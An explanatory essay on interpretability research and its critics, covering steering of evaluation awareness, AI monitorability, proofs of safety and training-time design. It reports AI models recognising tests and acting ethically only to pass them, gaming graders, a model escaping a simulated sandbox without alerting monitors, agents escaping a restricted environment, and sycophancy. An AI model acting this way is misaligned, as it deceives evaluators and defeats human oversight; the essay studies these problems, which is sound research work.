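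Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend *representation engineering*, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and then strengthens or weakens those patterns. Hendrycks helped develop it, so the recommendation is not neutral. Representation engineering is also a way of studying trained dense networks, so their disagreement with mechanistic interpretability is about method. They don't want developers to build transparent models, and their argument suggests that such models would be weak, because they think networks get their power from complexity.

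Potts (2025) replies to several such doubts in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He points out that biologists are not discouraged by the difficulty of understanding living things, and that neural networks should be much easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built.

Others say that interpretability has not improved any models, but Potts lists several cases in which it has. For example, discovering the circuit that completes repeated sequences such as "Ada Lovelace" led to better designs for state space models, an alternative to the transformer. However, Potts counts a lot of informal analysis as interpretability, which makes successes easier to find.

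Potts also considers an objection based on Sutton's bitter lesson, that improvements guided by interpretability will lose to plain scaling because they build in human knowledge. He answers with the example of word order. Early transformers labelled each word with its absolute position in the text. Researchers found better schemes by studying what the models had learned, and these schemes helped make today's very long inputs possible. More computation would not have fixed the old scheme, and the new ones contain no human knowledge about language.

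Writing in August 2025, Potts could not name a success for interpretability in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the instructions given to the model. As far as is publicly known, nobody found a circuit for the sycophancy. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely mainly on adversarial testing of its behaviour. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects those tests to fail eventually.

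### A test that stopped working

By December 2025, Nanda's team could point to a case in which reverse engineering had proved useful. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to zero, mainly because the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic dealt with this by *steering*, which means changing a model's activations while it runs. The researchers took a pair of prompts that differed in whether the situation looked like a test. Subtracting one set of activations from the other gives a direction v that roughly represents awareness of being tested. During the evaluation, they replaced the activations h with

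h′ = h − αv,

where α sets the strength of the change. With this awareness partly suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in about 8 percent of cases.

This is probably the best example so far of a safety assessment that needed access to a model's internals. The obvious alternative, rewriting the tests, is very hard to do so realistically that a capable model can't tell it is being tested. The 8 percent figure is inexact because steering may have side effects. Researchers have to check that they removed the model's awareness of being tested and didn't simply disturb the model.

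The work on Sonnet is a weak argument for reverse engineering. The researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model. They got their best results from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of investment.

### The split of December 2025

Cases like this led Nanda's team to announce that it had given up on complete reverse engineering and would now do *pragmatic interpretability*, which means using whatever works on specific safety problems. The team gives three main reasons.

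Models have become more interesting to study because they now recognise when they are being tested, exploit flaws in how people grade them, and sometimes seem to scheme. Researchers can therefore work on these problems directly instead of preparing for them.

Progress towards full understanding has also been disappointing. Dictionaries still leave large errors that show no sign of going away. If a researcher deletes one component of a network, others may take over its function, which makes the deleted component look less important than it is. Much of what a modern model does also depends on long chains of reasoning and outside tools, which makes the algorithm to be explained far more complicated.

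Finally, the team thinks that researchers easily fool themselves without a practical test. It recommends choosing a *proxy task*, which can be measured today and would indicate progress on a problem that matters for future AI, and trying the simplest methods first. The task need not be narrow, and could be finding a hidden goal or predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving someone. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and cares especially about the possibility that very powerful AI will arrive in two to five years.

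Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He thinks it would be like having a debugger, which lets programmers looking for a fault see what a program is actually doing. Having the program print messages as it runs gives them a few clues at a time and often a misleading picture. Gao thinks full understanding would matter most when different explanations predict the same behaviour, as they might if a model were scheming.

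Gao also argues that understanding will last longer than fixes made without it. Someone who doesn't know why a fix worked can't tell when it will stop working, and the most powerful future systems will probably be quite different from current ones.

Gao also rejects the claim that ambitious work lacks good tests. Researchers can test an explanation by replacing everything it treats as irrelevant with activations from other inputs and checking whether the model still performs well. By the strictest measures Gao can think of, every existing method scores exactly zero. Gao sees this as plenty of room for measurable progress, though a sceptic could see it as evidence that the field has achieved little so far.

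Gao cites striking progress since 2022. That year, researchers explained a simple behaviour of an ordinary language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500 in total, and the explanation left out the layers of neurons. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but it did so in its weight-sparse models rather than an ordinary one. Gao admits in a footnote that this makes the comparison harder, and guesses that the techniques will extend to existing models.

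The strongest evidence that people can fully understand a language model comes from networks designed to be understood. This is a problem for anyone who justifies studying dense networks by the hope of understanding them completely. The pragmatists avoid this problem because they have given up that hope, and they see no sign that inherently interpretable models will become efficient enough for the frontier. Guide Labs has since reported a much more efficient design, but most of its model is still opaque.

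One commenter on Gao's post asks what full understanding would mean. The commenter argues that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that answering even one question perfectly would require proof that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model affects the answer. If Gao would accept good but imperfect evidence, the commenter sees little difference between Gao's approach and the pragmatic one.

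Another commenter thinks pragmatic methods can achieve only a limited amount. If a probe flags deception and developers keep changing the model until the probe stops flagging it, the model may still deceive in a way the probe can't detect. Someone who understood the cause of the deception could correct it directly. This commenter would judge a research programme by whether it could produce useful results with ten years of effort and a lot of help from AI.

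### Handing the work to AI

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, thinks both camps are partly right. In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, he agrees with the pragmatists that research needs to be grounded in what models actually do, and with Gao that networks build complicated computations out of simpler ones and a good explanation has to use that structure. But he suspects that people will never fully understand networks by hand, and he proposes training AI assistants to do it.

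The assistant would learn from a task that it could do well only by knowing something about a network's internals, such as predicting the network's behaviour from its activations. Steinhardt and his colleagues have built a system like this called a *Predictive Concept Decoder*. Its encoder reduces the activations to a short list of concepts. Its decoder uses only that list to predict the model's behaviour or answer a user's questions about it. People can also read the list to check what an answer was based on. Such a system should improve with more data and computing power, which Steinhardt considers in the spirit of the bitter lesson.

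This could get around the problem of scale that worried Olah, but the assistant might understand the model without its users understanding either. Steinhardt suggests rewarding assistants for making claims that people can test, though nobody can test every claim about a frontier model.

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a related method, *natural language autoencoders*, in which Claude learns to translate its own activations into ordinary text. Anthropic's researchers warn that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which part of the text, and that the translation might describe something that isn't there.

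Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a reply to Nanda's team, uses this as an example of a wider problem. Pragmatic interpretability is supposed to judge research both by how much it teaches researchers about a model and by whether it improves some measure of safety. Yogesh expects the second standard to take over because its results are easier to read. Researchers would then do the extra work of studying a model's internals while competing with methods that don't require it, and they would drop any project that taught them something without improving the measure. He would rather they commit to one goal.

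Sparse autoencoders partly support this, since DeepMind made them a lower priority after a simpler method outperformed them. But the simpler method also used activations, and so did the steering of Sonnet 4.5, where methods that ignore a model's internals would have struggled. Working with internals can evidently be worth the effort. Yogesh makes a stronger case that this work may not produce much understanding.

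### What safety assessments relied on in 2026

Since then, looking inside models has become a regular part of some safety assessments. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, notes that Anthropic used steering in its alignment evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic examined model internals on a larger scale for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10 for signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect this awareness to something the model chose to do.

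| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

A test of behaviour alone could not have produced these figures. But cheema objects that they leave out how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, which is the most important thing. Anthropic says little or nothing about the direction or size of that change, so readers can't tell how far to discount the good results. The earlier work on Sonnet 4.5 did estimate it.

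Models' written output doesn't reliably show whether they recognize an evaluation. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but mentioned it in only 2.3 percent of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72 percent and 11 percent.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026, reports that in 96 percent of cases a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation. Good behaviour in a test is then weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere, although it may behave the same way. This gives evaluators more reason to look inside the model that people will use.

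The institute's other results support the same conclusion. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. In a simulated sandbox with the weakest protection, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The version tested had its safeguards switched off, and the monitor saw only the model's actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening faster than they expected.

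All this strengthens the case for studying the internals of deployed models, which for now are dense, but it doesn't show that the available methods are good enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four grounds for thinking that the company hasn't missed severe, pervasive misalignment in its models. The company's alignment assessment is only one of them. The others are its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, and the way it trained these models. The report lists as a limitation that awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes.

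METR examined that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from the models' misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not examine the models' activations themselves.

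In late 2026, auditors were still confident mostly because of what the models couldn't do, and that reason gets weaker as models become more capable. If interpretability had delivered what Olah hoped for, they could have based their confidence on what they found inside the models.

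## Would it be wiser to build systems that can be understood from the start?

Several critics had argued years earlier that if auditors can't tell whether a model is safe by looking inside it, perhaps nobody should rely on it. They suggested that safety researchers work instead on systems that people can understand or even prove safe. The critics differ widely on what those systems should be.

### Rudin on explaining black boxes

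Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that any explanation of a black box must be wrong. By an explanation she means a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, people could use it instead of the original. Otherwise it gets some cases wrong, and users don't know which. Rudin would not trust an explanation that disagreed with the original one time in ten.

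An imitation can also give the right answers for the wrong reasons. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that used race to imitate the scores, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin points out that COMPAS may not use race, but only things like age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. A model that did use race could still reproduce its scores fairly well because of that correlation.

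Her alternative to COMPAS is short enough to print in full:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by minimising

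(fraction of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it prevents at least one error per hundred cases. On data from Broward County, Florida, the three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information about each person. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of COMPAS forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73).

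Rudin calls it a myth that people must always trade accuracy for interpretability. She helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent. The team gained much more by reading its models to find and correct faults in the data and false assumptions. Its most accurate models were sparse ones with meaningful inputs.

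This evidence comes mostly from tables whose columns already have a meaning, and Rudin makes her strongest claims only about data of that kind. For computer vision, she accepts that deep learning performs much better than older methods, though she thinks designers can build in some interpretability without losing accuracy. COMPAS is also a weak comparison, because experts designed it by hand and Rudin believes people could understand it if its owner published it. The fact that three rules can match it is little evidence that a simple model could match a large language model.

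Reverse engineers also reply that they aren't building imitations of the network. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025) describes post-hoc explanations as correlational and approximate, and mechanistic ones as causal. A researcher who changes one part of a network and correctly predicts the effect has learned something about the network itself. With access to COMPAS, someone could have changed a defendant's recorded race, kept everything else the same, and checked whether the score changed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that faithfulness is well defined, so researchers can assess how well an explanation fits a model.

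A perfect explanation can still be useful. A program's source code and its compiled version do the same thing, but people can read only the source code. Olah hoped to recover something like source code from a network. Rudin could fairly answer that people should then run the recovered code instead of the network.

So far, though, the tools look much like the imitations Rudin had in mind. A sparse autoencoder is a second model that approximates the first. Anthropic's replacement model for tracing circuits chose the same next word as the original on only half of prompts. That figure isn't directly comparable with Rudin's 90 percent, because choosing among thousands of words is harder than predicting yes or no, but it isn't reassuring. Causal tests don't fully solve the problem either, since Méloux and colleagues found incompatible explanations that all passed them. Reverse engineers have a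 good answer to Rudin in principle, but they have shown that it works only for small networks and isolated circuits.

### Cars and elephants

David Krueger (2022), in *Cars and Elephants*, applies a similar criticism to advanced AI. He imagines someone who wants a car that is safe to drive, and who can either replace the faulty parts of a broken car or study how a healthy elephant works and tinker with it until it behaves predictably. Krueger compares mechanistic interpretability to working on the elephant. Repairing the car stands for the approach of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who wants to build AI from separate modules, probabilistic programs and formal methods.

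The analogy rests on a dilemma about whether intelligent behaviour follows from simple principles that people can recognise. If it does, it is unclear why extracting those principles from a trained network would be easier than building them in deliberately. If it doesn't, reverse engineering probably won't produce safe and competitive systems either. Krueger concludes that if people can build highly interpretable advanced AI without giving up much competitiveness, reverse engineering is probably not the best way to do it.

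Krueger acknowledges that this is a big "if". Krueger wrote the post in about an hour, calls it "handwavy", and does not claim that Russell's approach is clearly superior. Krueger was mainly puzzled that nearly everyone working on existential risk from AI seemed excited about interpretability and dismissive of Russell.

John Wentworth replied that nobody has a broken car to repair. He compared existing logical and probabilistic systems to the car in *The Flintstones*, which looks like a car only if you ignore the legs sticking out underneath. In his view, people don't yet know the mechanics and chemistry needed for an engine, and they study the elephant (the trained network) to learn them. Krueger answered that most interpretability researchers instead say they want to catch a model doing something bad, such as deceiving people, and that their job becomes much harder if they also have to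 learn the basic principles of intelligence from a network.

Neel Nanda argued that even if an advanced network consisted of understandable pieces, people might be unable to work out which pieces to build and how to connect them, and that training could do this more easily than human engineers. Ryan Greenblatt added that researchers don't need to understand every part of a model to get some evidence about whether it is lying. Krueger doubted that they would get much. Researchers who steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 have since learned something important about its behaviour while understanding very little of its internals, which supports Greenblatt's point. But their results did not provide anything close to the guarantee Krueger wanted.

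In a second post, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Reverse Engineering (follow-up to “cars and elephants”)*, Krueger says that reverse engineers start with the advanced systems that deep learning produces, which people don't understand, and try to make them better understood, while designers in Russell's tradition start with systems that people understand and try to make them more advanced. Krueger thinks competitiveness favours the first approach and safety favours the second, and suggests pursuing both.

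Krueger also considers a possible advantage of reverse engineering. Checking a solution is often much easier than finding one, as with a sudoku, so recognising a mechanism that training has already found might be easier than inventing it. But this assumes that people can reliably recognise a correct interpretation. Drori's pruned circuits are a reason to doubt that, because they looked convincing even though the model wasn't using them.

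A commenter on the second post pointed out that a well-designed system would still be hard to understand if it were large enough. Engineers can document every line of a large program and still miss bugs and unintended interactions. Before deploying such a system, they would need much the same skill that reverse engineers are developing now. Krueger agreed that they would have to test it, but thought the main obstacle was people's limited ability to understand any explanation of something so complex. It is unclear why reverse engineering would overcome that obstacle more easily than design.

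A designer has the clear advantage of knowing what each part is supposed to do. An engineer can compare a faulty component with its specification, but someone studying a trained network has no specification. Koen Holtman commented under the first post that engineers who prove programs safe gave up long ago on doing so for tangled code that had been patched until it passed its tests. Instead, they write a new program with the proof in mind. This isn't yet possible for language models, because nobody knows how to write one by hand.

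### Do names make a model readable?

Wentworth goes further in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* and denies that the supposedly transparent systems are transparent. His example is a small causal diagram in which the season affects whether it rains and whether someone turns on a sprinkler. Either can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. Wentworth thinks the diagram looks easy to understand mostly because of its labels.

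| Position in the diagram | One set of labels | Another set | No helpful labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cause | Season | Season | A7 |
| Two things it affects | Rain, sprinkler | Room temperature, exercise | Q2, K9 |
| Their joint effect | Wet pavement | Quality of sleep | M4 |
| Final effect | Slipperiness | Work done the next day | Z1 |

The mathematics can be the same in every column. A computer running the model doesn't use the words, and someone given only the last column would have to work out what M4 refers to in the world. Interpretability researchers face the same problem with a neuron. Wentworth suggests we may be lucky that deep learning is winning, because unlabelled neurons at least make our ignorance obvious.

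Several readers thought the title was too strong. One compared how many unlabelled quantities a person would have to identify. If a probabilistic program has five and a neural network doing the same job has 5,000, the program is easier to understand. But if the program has a trillion and the network a quadrillion, nobody can understand either. Another reader thought that people's own labelling mistakes would be easier to correct than those of an opaque process. That is true of systems built by hand, but such systems can't do what deep learning does. To compete, a probabilistic program would have to learn its structure from data, and would then contain huge numbers of unnamed parts.

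Wentworth's argument barely applies to Rudin's rules, because they use recorded facts, such as the defendant's age that CORELS takes from a form. A label becomes doubtful when it describes something the system infers for itself, and most parts of an advanced AI would represent such things. The labelled concepts in Guide Labs' language model have this weakness. Weight-sparse networks avoid it because they come without labels, but researchers still have to discover what each part means.

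### Casper's complaint about usefulness

Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, criticised the field from inside it in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of posts that began in 2023. Casper judges research by what an engineer could do with it, and accepts three kinds of evidence that someone has understood a network: predicting how it will handle new inputs, controlling it by editing its parts, or replacing it with a simpler program that does the same job. The method should also beat the alternatives. By this standard, Casper found most interpretability research unproductive, a conclusion Hendrycks and Hiscott later reached in AI Frontiers.

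One complaint was that researchers chose toy problems. In 2022, a team explained how GPT-2 finishes a sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John then hands somebody a drink. According to the team, the model finds all the names, discards any that occur twice, and outputs the one that remains, Mary. Casper tried a harder case. Alice tells Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, so Bob gives roller skates to somebody. Bob and Charlie are each named twice, so the rule would give Alice. GPT-2 correctly answered Charlie. The team had explained the model's behaviour on a narrow set of sentences, but not its wider ability to follow who gives what to whom.

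Toy problems also make the hardest part of the work, thinking of a hypothesis, look easy. People can write a program that does modular addition or detects curves, so they can guess how a network might do it. But developers use neural networks for tasks that nobody knows how to program. Casper thought mechanistic research could scale only if researchers automated the search for hypotheses, and he wanted them to drop other mechanistic work until they had done so.

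Casper also thought that safety researchers had produced few useful tools. People outside the safety community had already used a network's internals to remove biases and to find *trojans*, hidden behaviours planted in a network that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Casper helped create a benchmark that measures how well interpretability tools find trojans, which he discussed in an interview with Filan (2023). Finally, he thought the safety community did too little work on training networks to be interpretable.

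Later work has supported some of these criticisms. Casper warned that deleting parts of a network until the rest performs a task can produce a "frivolous" circuit that the whole network doesn't use. He cited work from 2020 in which researchers got networks to do tasks just by removing parameters that didn't help. In 2026, Drori found the same problem in weight-sparse transformers. Casper also objected to the two-minute test that Anthropic used for softmax linear units, and the team that designed the test no longer trusts it.

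Has anyone met his standard for usefulness? In 2024, Casper sorted interpretability research into five levels:

1. Researchers assert that they have understood something.
2. They make a simple prediction from their interpretation and confirm it.
3. They do something useful, but only in a toy or carefully chosen case.
4. They do something useful better than other methods can.
5. They reduce the risks of AI by more than they speed up its progress.

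Casper thought the field had barely reached the fourth level, with the study in which grandmasters learned AlphaZero's ideas, and he expected more soon. Forecasters then gave a 63 percent chance that sparse autoencoders or similar methods would beat ordinary methods on a practical task within a year, which Casper thought was too low. But in March 2025, Nanda's team reported that simple probes had beaten sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says of the team's first six months on autoencoders, "I honestly don't think I learned that much". The team began to make progress once it asked whether the technique was useful, as Casper had wanted researchers to do.

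The best answer to Casper so far comes from natural language autoencoders, Anthropic's method for translating activations into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation h in words and another to turn the description back into an activation ĥ. They rewarded both for making ĥ close to h, and measured success as

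1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means the description was no help, and 1 means it allowed a perfect reconstruction. Their models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Anthropic used the method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The method's descriptions of the model's internals suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the team to training data in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. The problem arose in a commercial model, and nobody had chosen it for its simplicity.

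Editing the descriptions also gave the researchers some control over the model. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted the difference into a change in the activations, and ran the model again. With a strong enough change, the model switched to the new rhyme about half the time. In a separate test, AI agents searched for the source of a model's planted misalignment, and agents with access to the descriptions did better than agents using other methods.

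This is only a partial answer, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't claim more. The descriptions contain false details, such as a king who appears nowhere in the text. They describe what an activation seems to represent but not how the network computed it, so they fall short of reverse engineering in Olah's sense. In AuditBench, tools that used only the models' answers still did best. Some work now seems to reach Casper's fourth level, but not much.

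Progress on automating hypotheses has been slower. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) describes a system that would propose explanations, test them, and predict the side effects of changing a model, but in January 2026 it was still largely a list of planned experiments. Work on transparent models has grown since Casper complained that it was neglected. The main examples are OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers and Guide Labs' Steerling.

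### Programs that come with proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose a more radical alternative. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, want the powerful AI systems that people deploy to be ordinary programs, each with a mathematical proof that it obeys certain rules. These systems would generally not be neural networks, which they consider far too messy to verify. They would proceed roughly as follows:

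1. Train neural networks to discover algorithms and knowledge.
2. Have people, with help from AI, write a formal specification of what the final program must and must not do.
3. Have AI write that program, either directly or by extracting what a network has learned.
4. Have AI prove that the program meets the specification.
5. Build chips that check the proof and refuse to run any program without one.

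Reverse engineering has an important place in this plan. Tegmark and Omohundro would use it to get knowledge out of a network, and would then leave the network behind. (Tegmark and Casper both went on to co-write the list of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues, so neither critic has turned away from the field.)

The plan could also avoid the alignment tax. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that neural networks are powerful because they are good at learning. Training can adjust a network's numbers gradually and measure whether each change helps, whereas searching through all possible Python programs is hopeless. But once a network has found a good algorithm, an ordinary program should be able to run it just as efficiently. If so, people could have the benefits of deep learning without deploying an opaque network.

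People wouldn't need to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. One standard checker takes only 300 lines of Python. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but splitting a theorem into smaller ones greatly reduces the search. A long proof might have 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, or about 10³⁰. If it splits into two halves with 2⁵⁰ candidates each, there are only about 2 × 10¹⁵ to search.

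In 2023, expecting AI to find the necessary proofs took some optimism. The best system Tegmark and Omohundro could cite had proved 82.6 percent of the theorems in one library, most of them far easier than research mathematics. In November 2026, Claude and the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, as they report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The proof bears out Tegmark and Omohundro's expectation that AI would learn to find very difficult proofs, though proving things about a large program is a different task.

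Mathematicians trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis have an exact statement of what to prove, but nobody has an exact statement of "safe". Even simple specifications are easy to get wrong. Suppose a programmer asks for a sorting program and specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, and an AI could prove that it does. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. People notice this omission quickly, but if the specification for a system that gives medical advice or runs a company leaves something out, they might notice only after something has gone wrong.

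Tegmark and Omohundro know this, and leave requirements such as not driving humanity extinct for later. They would start with narrower goals, such as proving that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Such proofs could be valuable even if AI models stay opaque. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a restricted environment during a test. An environment proven to have no way out could have stopped them, whatever was going on inside the models, provided the specification covered the route they took.

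Proofs about the physical world are weaker because they depend on a description of it. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's warning that a proof of safety based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. A proof that a drone will never enter a building can also fail for more ordinary reasons, such as a broken sensor or an outdated map.

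The third step has had the least success. People have recovered a complete algorithm from a network that does modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, and partial algorithms from larger networks. Nobody has extracted the abilities of a large language model and rewritten them as an ordinary program, so the claim that such a program would perform just as well is untested. If most of a model's ability consists of millions of small facts and associations, the program might be as large as the model and no easier to specify. An AI might instead write the program directly, without anyone examining a network, but Tegmark and Omohundro concede that this might require AI as capable as people, and some researchers fear it would be too late by then.

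They nevertheless call their approach the only path to controllable advanced AI. They appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a statement has a proof if it is true in every model of the axioms. Computers have a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a hostile AI might find it. This is sound in principle, because one could prove a property of a finite machine by checking every state. But a machine with just 300 bits of memory has about 10⁹⁰ states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so a safe system may have no proof that anyone could find. The theorem gives a good reason to want proofs, but it doesn't show that systems without a known proof are unsafe.

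### Is the poor record of transparent models a result of neglect?

All these critics could also argue that if transparent models look weak, it may be because developers and researchers have put enormous effort into dense networks and very little into the alternatives.

Rudin describes how this could sustain itself. Researchers believe that interpretable models are less accurate, so they don't try to build them. Universities train students in deep learning, and standard software offers little for other methods. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, says that most people who use machine learning "do not even make an *attempt*" at an interpretable model. Companies also have a reason to avoid these models, since customers won't pay to license one as simple as three short rules.

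CORELS shows that some effort can make a very hard computational problem solvable. Finding the best possible list of rules by trying every list could take longer than the age of the universe. Rudin's group proved theorems that ruled out most lists and wrote specialised software to search the rest. The program then solved the Broward County problem in under a minute. Similarly, verifying even a small operating system with machine-checked proof once took people years, and the method looked impractical for most purposes until AI became good at it.

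For language models, the evidence is mixed. Steerling supports the argument from neglect, because a small company found a form of transparency with a far smaller penalty than many people expected. But it left most of the network opaque. Researchers who have tried to make the whole computation readable have run into obstacles that money might not remove. Anthropic had plenty of computing power when it gave up on single-meaning neurons. Its reason was mathematical. If a network has fewer neurons than features, training will favour neurons with several meanings however much anyone spends.

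The 100-fold to 1,000-fold compute penalty for weight-sparse models is harder to interpret. It arises partly because AI chips are built for full tables of numbers, and companies design them that way because dense networks already dominate. To that extent, past investment makes sparse models look worse than they are. But developers would adopt sparse weights for purely commercial reasons if doing so saved enough computation, as they have already done with mixtures of experts. Neglect of readability therefore can't fully explain why they haven't adopted sparse weights.

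Low investment may also be a sensible response to poor prospects. The shortage of researchers working on transparent models could be a cause of the approach's apparent weakness or a result of it. The impression of neglect may also be exaggerated in places. Holtman suspected that interpretability seemed more popular on the AI safety forums than it was, because enthusiasts posted more often.

Better evidence would show how the penalty changes as models grow and as researchers gain experience. Guide Labs has measured the effect of scale for its concept module, over a thousandfold range of compute. Gao and colleagues found that weight-sparse models became hard to keep readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, but theirs was an early attempt. If several groups worked on the problem for a few years and the penalty stayed above 100-fold, neglect would not explain it well, whereas a fall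 to twofold would show that the critics were right about how much the field was missing.

One of Rudin's policy proposals would help produce this evidence. She suggests requiring any organisation that introduces a black box for high-stakes decisions to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Frontier developers could do something similar with small models, by training a transparent one alongside an ordinary one and publishing the difference in performance. They would not have to deploy the transparent model, and the comparison would cost a tiny fraction of a frontier training run.

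## Can understanding guide training without a new architecture?

A developer can keep a dense network and still use interpretability to influence what it learns. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) argue in *Gradient Routing* that developers don't need to understand an AI system fully, and that it might be enough to control a few things that matter for safety, such as hazardous knowledge or the capacity for deception. OpenAI's bridges between sparse and dense models also leave the dense model in place, but they only help people understand it.

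### Choosing what a model learns

Goodfire calls its version of this idea *intentional design*. Its February 2026 essay, *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, describes ordinary training as guess-and-check. Developers train a model, test it, adjust the data and try again, without seeing what each example teaches the model. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* cites the case of the sycophantic GPT-4o. Before its release, some of OpenAI's testers reported that the model felt "off", but they had no good way to find out why.

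The proposal depends on the *gradient*, which measures how fast a model's loss would change if each of its numbers increased slightly. *Backpropagation* calculates the gradient by working backwards from the loss through the layers. *Gradient descent* then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

Goodfire's example is a text in which a model does simple mathematics while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts improves the model's mathematics and also teaches it to talk like a pirate all the time. Intentional design would separate the two lessons:

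1. Run the model on the text and calculate the gradient g for its activations at each word.
2. Compare g with the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. For a feature with direction d and activation z, the score is the average over all words of z × (d · g). A large score, positive or negative, means that the text would change the model's use of that feature.
3. Read the features' labels and choose which changes to keep. A person could do this by writing "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate", or a language model could do it by following a written set of principles.
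4. Alter the update so that the model learns only the chosen lessons.

The last step is difficult because simply deleting the pirate direction from the gradient doesn't stop the model from learning pirate speech. If g is (3, 4) and the second number represents pirate speech, deleting that direction leaves (3, 0). But the text still contains pirate words, and predicting them still lowers the model's loss. A real network has thousands of other directions, so training eventually produces another representation of pirate speech.

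Goodfire therefore tries not to work against gradient descent. The essay doesn't give the details of Goodfire's own algorithm, but lists several methods that inspired it. One is preventative steering, in which researchers add the unwanted direction to the activations during training. The model can then predict the pirate words with the direction's help, so gradient descent doesn't need to change the weights to produce them. The researchers stop adding the direction once training is over.

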